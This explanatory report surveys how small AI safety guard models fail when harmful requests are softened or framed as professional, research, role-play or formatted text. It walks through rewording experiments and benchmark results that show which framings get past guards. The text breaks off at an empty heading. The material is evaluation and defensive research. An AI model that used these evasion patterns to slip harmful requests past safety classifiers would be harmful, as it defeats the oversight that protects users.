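# How persona and text-format framing cause small safety guard models to miss harmful requests

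## What small guard models do and what framing means

A guard model is a classifier that judges whether a prompt or an answer is safe. Companies that build chatbots, coding assistants and similar products on a large AI model (the protected model) often run a guard alongside it, in addition to the large model's own safety training. A small guard has up to about 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and many have far fewer.

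Many small guards are known to miss a harmful request when it comes as a professional's task, a story, a document or a piece of code, even though they flag the same request when the user states it plainly. Framing is the choice of the text around the request, which is called the wrapper.

### Where a guard sits and what it reads

An input guard reads the user's prompt before the protected model answers it, and an output guard reads the answer before the user sees it. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, blocking a prompt early saves the cost of running the main model, while checking the answer catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. Some products use only one of the two guards, and others send the prompt and answer to a single guard in one call.

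Some guards sit in less common positions. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against attempts to get round a model's safety training, includes guards that read the protected model's internal features while it computes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes the streaming version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which checks an answer token by token (a word or piece of a word at a time) as the protected model generates it. Some guards never block anything and only sort logged conversations for human reviewers.

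Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known example of a guard's input and output. Its input, as described in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required output format. The guard returns "safe" or "unsafe", and follows "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. The probability of the first output token can serve as a score.

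None of the four parts contains independent evidence about who the user is. If a user claims to be a doctor, the guard receives that claim only as text and has no way to verify it.

### Why guards are small

A guard runs on every message, including the great majority that are harmless, and Artificial Analysis calls it "a tax on every request". Product teams can hide part of the delay it adds by running an input check alongside the main model. An output check is harder to hide, because the product may have to hold text back until the check is done. Meta's researchers built Llama Guard on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the smallest of the three available, mainly because it was easier to use and cheaper to run.

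A small guard model can detect harmful answers about as well as a large general-purpose model, in less time and for less money. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, including large general-purpose models instructed to act as guards. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard detected 95.8% of harmful answers and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 detected 95.4%, and neither flagged any harmless answers. Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds per item and cost about 9 cents per thousand items, while GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds and cost about 95 cents. The prompts behind these answers were unambiguous by design, so the results don't show whether Qwen3Guard would also match GPT-5.2 on framed cases.

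A guard's speed depends only partly on its size. A guard that writes out its verdict has to generate it one token at a time. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) timed several guards on short texts using the same graphics processor. Their own model, which has 0.3 billion parameters and generates no text, took 26 milliseconds, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma took only 85 milliseconds because its whole output is a single yes or no.

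### Four types of guard

The simplest type is the keyword filter, a rule that flags any text containing listed words or patterns. It needs almost no compute and is easy to inspect, but it flags both a news report about a crime and a request for help committing one if both contain a listed word. The other three types are semantic classifiers, which are trained models intended to judge what a text means. Experiments are needed to show how far they do this and how far they also rely on keywords.

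Small encoder classifiers read the whole input at once and output a score for each label. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 open guards, among which the encoders had between 110 and 270 million parameters. Some encoders can only take short inputs. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which comes in versions of 22 and 86 million parameters, has a window of 512 tokens, and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each one.

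Llama Guard made fine-tuned language models a standard type of guard model. Developers train a general language model further on labelled conversations until it reliably produces verdicts. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues collected 13,997 labelled prompts and responses and used three quarters of them for training. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion.

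The last type of guard reasons over a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with the traditional classifier, which never sees the policy its human labellers applied and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common. A policy-reading guard receives the rules together with the text and works through them step by step before giving a conclusion, so a developer can change the rules without retraining the guard. This takes more time and computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches, and acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

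Small guards still have a use alongside larger models such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to select relevant content, then passes that content to its internal reasoning model. Content the small classifier misses never gets the reasoning model's more careful review.

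These types overlap. Llama Guard also takes a list of categories as input, though its training ties it to one particular list. Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard described in Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), takes a policy as a plain-language yes-or-no question and returns a score from a single token, without written reasoning.

Moderation began with keyword lists and moved on to trained classifiers for online comments, such as the Perspective API and the moderation services of OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure. Inan and colleagues found these tools poorly suited to AI conversations because they did not distinguish a user's message from an assistant's, each enforced one fixed policy, and outside developers could not retrain them. Llama Guard, which Meta released with open weights in December 2023, fixed all three problems. WildGuard and ShieldGemma followed in 2024, and Qwen3Guard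 and gpt-oss-safeguard in the autumn of 2025. The newest guards tend to produce numerical scores using little compute. GLiGuard appeared in May 2026 and Shieldstral in August. Iris Content Guard (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) followed in November and returns 14 category scores in one pass. It has 28.7 billion parameters but uses only 3.2 billion of them for any one token, so it needs only as much compute as a small model.

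### Harmful content and attack patterns

The term "guard" covers both tools that detect harmful content and tools that detect attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The security study *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) treats these as two separate yes-or-no questions. The first is whether a text gives substantive help with harmful behaviour, and the second is whether an input is an attempt to defeat the safeguards in order to obtain unsafe content.

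Llama Prompt Guard 2 detects only attacks, and labels any text "benign" or "malicious". Meta trained it on a large collection of known attacks. Meta distinguishes jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to override a model's safety features, from prompt injections. In a prompt injection, third-party text, such as a web page the model reads, makes the model carry out unintended instructions.

A harmful request from a supposed auditor doesn't have to try to override anything, so a detector of known attacks may find no pattern to match, leaving the content guard to catch it. The detector can also make the opposite error and mistake a harmless question inside an elaborate role-play for a jailbreak. Waibl and colleagues label such prompts benign because they are testing for harmful intent, not adversarial form, and they found that dedicated jailbreak detectors often flag these prompts anyway.

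Some products check for both harmful content and jailbreak attempts. Qwen3Guard lists "jailbreak" as a category of unsafe content. GLiGuard scores 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies separately, and its developers left the jailbreak result out of the default verdict because it caused false alarms on borderline prompts.

### Persona, goal and format

Persona framing gives the speaker or the AI a role, such as an auditor, a doctor or a fictional character. Goal framing gives the request an acceptable purpose, such as research, training or compliance. Format framing puts the request in an unusual text structure, such as a form, code, a script or a long document.

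Published classifications group these framings somewhat differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) separates role play from "benign context framing", which presents a request as part of academic research or a controlled experiment. It puts jokes, stories and imagined scenarios in a third category, fictional framing. Fiction can be persona framing, when a character makes the request, or format framing, when the whole prompt is a script, and it is often both.

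A mild example is a request for help forging a doctor's note to get a day off work. With persona framing, the requester might appear as a personnel manager, or the AI might be given the part of a work-shy character in a comedy. Goal framing could present the note as practice material for staff learning to spot forgeries. With format framing, the note might be an empty field in a longer office form or the text that a short program is supposed to print, and no role or purpose is needed.

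In each version the AI would produce much the same note. But some personnel managers do train staff to spot forgeries, and for them the context is true and the request reasonable. Written policies allow for this. Under the policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for testing gpt-oss-safeguard, a sensitive topic is safe when a user raises it for education, news, fiction, prevention or defence "without seeking to enable harm". The exemption is sensible because a guard would otherwise block teachers and novelists, but it also allows a persona or a goal to make a harmful request resemble the exempt cases.

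Explicitness is separate from framing. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, defines it as how directly a prompt's wording states its aim, regardless of what the prompt requests. A user can ask for the forged note outright or ask vaguely how people get such notes, both without a persona, goal or format. Wrappers often lower explicitness because a professional or a narrator tends to put things less bluntly. An experiment that changes both the wrapper and the explicitness cannot show which one the guard reacted to.

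### Measuring a guard

Suppose a guard checks 10,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones and flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 40% of the harmful ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| All prompts | 140 | 9,960 | 10,100 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags, here 40%, and the other 60% is the miss rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, here 1%. Of the guard's 140 flags, 40 are correct, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is about 29%. When harmful prompts are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a guard that never flagged anything would be right on 99% of all prompts, which is higher than this guard's 98.4%.

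Discrimination is recall minus the false-positive rate, so here it is 0.40 − 0.01 = 0.39. It is 1 when the guard flags every harmful prompt and no harmless ones, and 0 when the verdict carries no information about harm, as with a guard that flags 30% of harmful prompts and 30% of harmless ones.

Many benchmarks instead report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.33 in the example. If the test had 100 harmless prompts rather than 10,000, the same guard with the same two error rates would score 0.57. Unlike discrimination, F1 depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, which varies widely between tests. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot traffic, are toxic, whereas 55% of the samples that Harsh and colleagues assembled are unsafe.

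Most guards can give a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. If a lower threshold gave the guard in the example 60% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, its discrimination would rise to 0.55, but it would raise 560 flags, 500 of them wrong. That might be acceptable for a child-safety service but probably not for a consumer chatbot. To compare guards fairly, researchers fix the false-positive rate first. Karne sets each guard's threshold so that it flags 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations, and Ovalle and colleagues allow a 5% false-positive rate.

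Fixing the rate can change how models rank. On the Iris developers' test set, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly matched Iris on F1 for requests, with 88.5% against 88.8%. Under the 5% limit, it caught 46.6% of harmful requests, compared with 78.6% for Iris. Ovalle and colleagues attribute the gap to reasoning models' scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and leave little room to adjust a threshold. Choosing which labels count as unsafe can also act as a threshold. When Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe, recall rose from 47% to 84% and precision fell from 89% to 69%.

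AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. However, AUROC also covers thresholds no operator would choose. On indirectly worded requests in Karne's tests, Qwen3Guard, the guard in the table, had an AUROC of 0.85 but flagged only 40% at a 1% false-positive rate.

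Testing a guard on framed prompts also requires matched controls, which are harmless requests in the same wrapper or wording style as the harmful ones. If a guard flags 90% of harmful role-play prompts and 85% of harmless ones, its discrimination is only 0.05, which suggests that it is reacting to the role-play. Without the matched controls, the 90% rate would make the guard look robust. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic would not reveal the problem, because ordinary traffic contains few such wrappers.

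### A missed request and an answered one

When a guard misses a harmful prompt, the prompt goes to the protected model, which may still refuse it, so harm requires both the guard and the model to fail. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guard allows the prompt (or, for an output guard, the answer) and a judge finds the model's response harmful. They report the pass-guardrail rate, which is the share of attempts that the guard lets through, and the attack success rate, which is the share that get a harmful response out of the whole system.

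A guard's miss rate overstates how often users obtain something harmful, and the gap can be large. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 57% of their test prompts unsafe but only 45% of the final answers, even though two of the four models that wrote the answers had their refusal behaviour suppressed. A jailbreak's success rate against a model also does not give a guard's miss rate. Waibl and colleagues object to benchmarks that reuse such jailbreaks to score guards, because the attackers often tuned the prompts to one model.

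Recall also doesn't show whether a guard catches the harmful requests that the protected model would answer. Suppose that the model in the worked example would refuse 85 of the 100 harmful prompts on its own and answer the other 15. The guard correctly flags 40 of the 100, so its recall is 40% regardless of which prompts it flags. It prevents no harmful answers if all 40 are among the 85 that the model would refuse anyway, and it prevents all 15 if the 40 include every prompt that the model would answer.

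In Karne's measure, a request "leaks" only if the guard misses it and the model answers it, which means complying in at least one of eight attempts. Every guard in the study caught a smaller share of the requests the model answered than of those it refused, so the guards did worse on the requests that could leak.

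## Experiments that reword a request and keep its intent

Requests that a model answers may be harder for guards to catch because the harms are less serious, or because the wording gets past both the guard and the model. Comparing different requests can't separate these explanations, because the requests differ in subject as well as wording. Some researchers therefore rewrite a single request several times without changing what it asks for, and record how the guard's verdict changes.

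### Three versions of 647 requests

In September 2026, Karne reworded 647 harmful requests from three public test sets, Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, while keeping their intent. Each request has an indirect version that only implies the aim, a direct version that states it in neutral language, and a blunt version that states it without softening.

Each original text was kept as the version for the level it already matched, and the language model Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, wrote the other two versions. Of the originals, 335 were blunt, 298 were direct and only 14 were indirect. The test sets that developers use to score guards therefore contain very little indirect wording. *Intent Laundering* (2026) similarly found that public safety datasets overuse wording that gives the harm away, which may help explain why guards score so well on them.

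Two language models checked every rewrite. They scored its explicitness from 1 to 10, and neighbouring levels had to differ by at least two points. They accepted a rewrite as the same request as the original only if a full answer to either one would also satisfy the other. On average, the indirect versions scored 3.3, the direct ones 6.2 and the blunt ones 9.1.

Two people then checked 100 of the sets with the versions in shuffled order. One found that all three versions made the same request in 97% of the sets, and the other found this in all of them. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of sets. But they ranked all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33% of sets, mostly because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. Guessing would give 17%. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two levels is therefore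 well supported, but the one between direct and blunt is weak.

Karne started with 714 requests. The rewriting model refused 29 of them, mostly on biological subjects, and another 38 did not yield three clearly distinct versions. The results therefore provide little evidence about biological threats, or about requests that are plainly harmful in any wording.

### Flag rates at each level

Three of the four guards in the experiment are small: WildGuard and the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. The fourth is the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasoned over a written policy modelled on Llama Guard's categories. Each guard kept the same threshold, set at 1% false positives, for all three levels. The table gives the share of the 647 requests that each guard flagged.

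| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Every guard flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. Most of the increase came between indirect and direct wording, the contrast that the human checkers confirmed. Between those two wordings, the share of requests flagged rose by 62 percentage points for Llama Guard 3, 49 for Qwen3Guard, 34 for WildGuard and 15 for gpt-oss-safeguard.

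Length does not explain the pattern. The median indirect version has 46 tokens, the blunt one 32 and the direct one 20. If flagging rates rose or fell steadily with length, guards would flag either the indirect or the direct versions most.

gpt-oss-safeguard was the steadiest guard when requests were reworded, though it also caught the fewest blunt requests. Its size, its written policy or its step-by-step reasoning could each explain the steadiness, and one experiment with one such model isn't enough to tell which. However, between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next, because its scores bunch so tightly near 1 that numerical noise decides some verdicts. Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.

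Karne rewrote 2,000 harmless prompts indirectly as matched controls. Qwen3Guard flagged 0.6% of them and Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.5%, so discrimination on indirect requests is about 0.39 for Qwen3Guard and 0.15 for Llama Guard 3. Indirect wording alone rarely causes either guard to flag a prompt, and almost all of their errors at this level are missed harmful requests.

### Recall on the requests that the model answers

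To find the requests that could leak, Karne sent each version eight times to Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. The model complied at least once with 12 of the 647 requests in blunt wording, 71 in direct wording and 340 in indirect wording.

Qwen3Guard's 99% recall on bluntly worded requests is a poor measure of the protection it gives, because the model it guards would have refused all but 12 of them anyway. The guard caught 9 of those 12. With indirect wording, the model answered 340 requests, and Qwen3Guard caught about 88 of them. A benchmark made up mainly of blunt requests would give a guard a high score mostly for catching requests that the model would have refused without it.

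The next table gives recall at the indirect level, separately for the 307 requests that the model refused and the 340 that it answered. The last column gives the number of requests that the guard let through at a level where the model answers, out of 344 that the model refused on all eight attempts in blunt wording but answered in at least one softer version.

| Guard | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Passed, out of 344 |
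|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |

Even the best of the four passed 44% of the requests that softer wording unlocked, and Llama Guard 3 passed 93%.

The two recall columns cover different requests, so severity could still explain the difference if the model answers the milder requests and the guards flag the worse ones. Karne therefore split the results into eight categories of harm. In every category, the four guards' pooled recall was higher on refused requests, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. That rules out subject matter as the main cause, though requests within a category can also differ in severity. The 344 unlocked requests are better evidence on severity because each request is compared with itself.

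A separate team found a similar overlap between what guards flag and what models refuse. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 15 models on harmful and harmless requests, reworded or put into persuasive and jailbreak-style framings. When they controlled for whether a request was harmful and what share of the other models refused it, a one-standard-deviation rise in Llama Guard 3's score was associated with nearly double the odds that a given model refused. Llama Guard 3 has access only to the text, not to these models, so the guard and the models must be responding to some of the same features of the prompt.

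This overlap makes it hard to judge a guard's contribution from the behaviour of the whole system. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guard itself was responsible for anywhere from none to nearly all of the refusals credited to it, depending on the test setting.

Karne repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the protected model. It answered 482 of the indirect requests, including 470 that the softer wording unlocked. The guards passed between 195 and 422 of the unlocked requests. Three of the guards again caught a clearly larger share of refused indirect requests than of answered ones, while gpt-oss-safeguard caught about the same share of both. The gap between refused and answered requests therefore depends on the pairing of guard and model, but in every pairing the guard passed many unlocked requests.

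### How much depends on the threshold

With some guards, accepting more false positives catches many more of the unlocked requests. When Karne raised the allowed false-positive rate from 1% to 10%, WildGuard missed 39 requests instead of 177, and Qwen3Guard missed 85 instead of 245. Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. However, a guard that flags one in ten ordinary messages would be unacceptable in most products. Combining two guards barely helped when their combined false-positive rate was held to the original 1%.

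The results also depend on which harmless messages are used to set the threshold. The main experiment used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With a second collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the guards needed stricter thresholds to keep false alarms at 1%, and WildGuard then let through 258 of the 344 requests and Qwen3Guard 330. The direction of the wording effect is reliable, but the exact miss rates may not carry over to an operator's own traffic.

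When Karne counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe and kept false positives at 1%, the model let through 290 of the 344 requests, 45 more than before. Counting the label as unsafe nearly doubled recall in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, but that benchmark did not cap the false-positive rate.

### Whether a softer request is a milder one

Karne graded the answers to the softened requests against the original requests. This tests whether the softer wording asks for less, in which case the guard would be right to let it through and the model would be right to answer. If it did ask for less, the answers should mostly have failed to deliver what the original asked for.

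For 297 of the 344 unlocked requests (86%), two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Two people also compared 200 of the answers with the original requests. One judged 194 of the 200 harmful, and the other rated only 198 and judged all of them harmful.

The objection may still hold for some of the remaining 47 requests. The counting rule also matters, since a user who asked once would get a harmful answer less often than one who asked eight times. Errors by the automatic judge partly offset this. It labeled as evasive some answers that the human annotators counted as compliant, so 340 is probably too low a count of the indirect requests that the model would answer.

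Another version of the objection is that rewording a request can change who is likely to send it. A vague question about how people get forged doctor's notes could come from an employee who wants one or a manager who suspects one. A blunt demand for a forged note is much less likely to come from the manager. Karne's checks show that the same answer would satisfy each version, but they can't show that the same mix of people would send each one. To that extent, a lower harm score for indirect wording is reasonable, because the text contains less evidence of a bad purpose.

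Whether a guard should still flag such a request is a question of policy, and test sets differ on it. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), some benchmarks let borderline prompts through, assuming the model will answer them safely, while others filter them out before they reach the model. The lenient policy is sensible when that assumption holds, but at least 297 of the unlocked requests led to a harmful answer when let through. An output guard might have caught some of those answers, but Karne tested the guards only on prompts.

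### Paraphrases with no change of tone

Karne changed the tone of each request on purpose. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, studied the smaller differences that arise naturally when people say the same thing in different words, rather than attacks. They paraphrased the model's answers, not the user's prompts, so their study concerns output guards.

Pinneri and Louizos tested six guards: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 with 2 and 8 billion, and ShieldGemma with 2 and 9 billion. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the answers, paraphrased them, and discarded any paraphrase it classified as having a different meaning. Each guard gave every text a safety score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counted as unsafe. They recorded a label flip when at least one paraphrase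 of an answer scored on the other side of 0.5 from the original.

Paraphrasing an answer often changed a guard's verdict from unsafe to safe, but rarely from safe to unsafe. Among answers that a guard first judged unsafe, between 59% and 80% had at least one paraphrase that the same guard judged safe. Among answers first judged safe, between 0.5% and 4.3% had a paraphrase that the guard judged unsafe. Even when the guard was confident, with an original score below 0.25, between 36% and 75% of the answers flipped. Several of those rates are round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that few answers scored that low.

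Larger guards were not consistently more stable in their verdicts. Among answers first judged unsafe, the smaller Llama Guard 3 changed its verdict on 79% and the larger on 59%, but the smaller Granite Guardian changed its verdict on 67% and the larger on 80%.

These rates overstate how often a single rewording changes a verdict, because one flip among many paraphrases is enough to count. A flip can also correct an error, as when the guard wrongly calls the original request unsafe and then calls a paraphrase safe.

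The check on meaning is a more serious weakness. Pinneri and Louizos compared their judge with human ratings of sentence pairs, and at the similarity level they adopted, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. Accepting only its most confident decisions raised that to between 83% and 92%, but excluded most genuine paraphrases. In one of their examples, an instruction not to let anyone in becomes an instruction to prevent unauthorised access. Llama Guard 3's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90, but the second instruction allows people with permission to enter, so some change in the score is defensible.

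Pinneri and Louizos also used paraphrased refusals and agreeing replies that people had written and checked, and these are better evidence. For the larger Llama Guard 3, every refusal had an average safety score of about 0.96 or higher, and on most prompts the wording made almost no difference. On a few prompts, however, rewording a polite refusal changed its score by as much as 0.99, from almost certainly safe to almost certainly unsafe. Declining to answer is harmless however it is worded, so the guard was clearly reacting to something other than meaning.

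### When rewording has little effect

A later study found much more stable verdicts. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that check the actions of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). They reworded the user's instruction in English in six ways, including typing errors and a human paraphrase, while keeping the agent's actions the same. They also tested a version with only the spacing changed, to measure how often a verdict flips for no meaningful reason.

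English rewording changed the general-purpose models' verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the spacing change did. ShieldAgent, a 7-billion-parameter model built for this task, was the least stable, with a difference of 3.5 points. In almost every case, recall fell little or not at all.

In Karne's experiment, the guard receives only the reworded harmful request, while in the agent study it judges a proposed action that it can read in full, however the user's instruction is worded. One of the strongest models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave identical verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the instruction. Their rewordings also had to avoid adding urgency or permission, which are among the changes most likely to matter. The stable verdicts are encouraging for guards that can inspect an action, but they don't show that a prompt classifier would be equally stable.

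The spacing test is still a useful warning about small effects, because the general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing changed. Pinneri and Louizos have no comparable baseline for their flip rates. Karne's main result is that the small guards' flag rates fell by 34 to 62 points. Noise is a less likely explanation for that drop, because random flips go in both directions and would largely cancel out over 647 requests.

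### Explicitness as one part of a framing

Wording alone can therefore change a guard's verdict. However, Karne's levels do not fully separate explicitness from framing, because the indirect versions could use a hypothetical, a fictional frame, a third party or a pretext. Some indirect versions thus contain light persona or goal framing, and the drop in flag rates from direct to indirect wording includes the effect of those frames.

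*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) tested the effect of wording more cleanly, though on protected models rather than guard models. It took harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse and replaced a single word with a synonym, adding no role, purpose or story. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. This shows that safety training can make a model sensitive to vocabulary even without any framing.

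Zaratiana and colleagues report both kinds of failure in their review of errors by the guard model GLiGuard. They list harmful requests in indirect language with no explicit harm terms, and separately list requests inside elaborate fiction or role play. They don't measure how much each contributes to the errors.

These experiments mostly don't test format. Karne's requests are short messages, with a median length under 50 tokens at every level. They don't test how a guard responds to the same request inside a program, an office form or a multi-page document, where the harmful part may be a small fraction of the text.

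The harmful requests are also all single messages in English. Other languages may add errors. For the nine guards in the agent study with fewer than 13 billion parameters, Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that translating the instruction into French changed the verdict 1.5 percentage points more often than the spacing change did, and translating it into Amharic changed the verdict 4.4 points more often than the spacing change.

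Longer interactions could also reveal effects that a single reply does not. In *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) gave three Qwen3 models 52 harmful tasks worded in six Korean forms, including polite, authoritative and urgent ones. None of the models gave an unsafe reply when it could only write text. With access to tools, they broke safety rules in 6% to 15% of runs when the wording was urgent, compared with 0% to 5% when it was neutral. The differences between urgent and neutral wording were not statistically significant in a follow-up with closer controls. Kim did not test any guard models.

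## Benchmark comparisons on professional, research and role-play prompts

Rewording experiments test a few hundred requests on a handful of guards and try to change one thing at a time. Benchmarks are less controlled, but they cover more guards and more kinds of prompt, including the professional, research and role-play framings that the rewording experiments mostly leave out.

### Ten guards and 145 new prompts

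Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections: 100 plainly harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set, 700 jailbreak prompts and 500 harmless messages. The other 145 were new, including 47 with a research framing and 28 with a business framing.

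The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young gives separate results for nine guards, and all of them did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

The next table gives error rates for several kinds of harmful prompt. The last column counts only prompts that a guard passed as safe, while the column before it also counts outputs with no readable verdict.

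| Kind of prompt | Number | All errors | Passed as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business framing | 28 | 97% | 87% |
| Borderline topics | 10 | 89% | 88% |
| Elaborate scenarios, including fiction | 10 | 84% | 81% |
| Emotional or social pressure | 10 | 84% | 82% |
| Research framing | 47 | 77% | 74% |
| Public jailbreak collections | 700 | 55–57% | 45–46% |
| JailbreakBench, by category | 100 | 9–28% | 8–24% |

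These percentages are consistent with nine guards each judging the 28 business prompts, for a total of 252 verdicts. Only eight verdicts were correct, and seven of those came from the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. Those seven don't show much skill, because Llama Guard flagged 25% of the business prompts but also wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless prompts in the whole test.

Role-play prompts were difficult too. At least seven of the ten guards failed on each of 291 prompts, which Young describes as mostly role-play jailbreaks and research-framed requests. Only 145 of the prompts tested were new, so at least half of these 291 were public.

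### How far recall fell

Accuracy is a poor way to compare guards' performance across the two sets because the sets contain different shares of harmful prompts. Young labelled 135 of the 145 new prompts (93%) harmful, while 62% of the public prompts are labelled harmful. A guard that flagged nothing would score 7% on the new prompts and 38% on the public ones. Any guard that rarely flags prompts will therefore seem to do much worse on the new set, even if its recall is the same on both.

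Young's totals are enough to estimate recall on each set. The new set has only ten harmless prompts, so a guard's recall on that set must fall within a fairly narrow range, however many of the ten it got right. The table gives these estimates, along with discrimination over all 1,445 prompts. Unreadable outputs count as errors.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new | Discrimination |
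|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91% | 34% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 0.73 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87% | 42% | 84–85% | 37–44% | 0.70 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 85% | 47% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 0.65 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66% | 28% | 48–49% | 22–30% | 0.39 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 65% | 24% | 48–49% | 19–26% | 0.35 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 58% | 30% | 32–34% | 24–32% | 0.28 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 61% | 51% | 58–59% | 47–55% | 0.22 |
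| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51% | 25% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 0.19 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56% | 50% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 0.16 |

Qwen3Guard became much worse at detecting harmful requests, with recall dropping from about 90% to about a third. WildGuard and the newer Granite Guardian also lost a large part of their recall. The larger Llama Guard 3 had about the same recall on both sets, and its 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts.

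The same problem affects Young's main recommendation, which is to judge guards by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 does best on that measure, with a drop of 6.5 points, but its recall was close to 50% on both sets and it misclassified 34% of harmless prompts. Random guessing would rank above it, because its accuracy would be 50% on both sets, with no drop.

### Harmless-looking prompts with a harmful label

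Some of the new prompts Young published don't look harmful, but Young labeled them harmful, so a guard that passed them was counted as wrong. One asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). Another asks which household chemicals people should never mix. A third comes from a customer who wants a late refund because a grandmother has died.

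Other examples are more clearly harmful, such as a request for ways to extract confidential information from a competitor's employees. Young published only a few examples of each kind, so outsiders can't tell what share of the 135 harmful labels is doubtful. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89. This suggests they applied the same standard, but that standard may not match the policies the guards' developers had in mind. A refund request, for example, falls outside most lists of harms.

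The estimated recall on new prompts is probably too low, because some of the supposed misses were reasonable decisions. The test also can't show how often the guards would flag an innocent professional who writes in the same style, because the new set has only ten harmless prompts and no matched controls.

### Model size, templates and guards that answer

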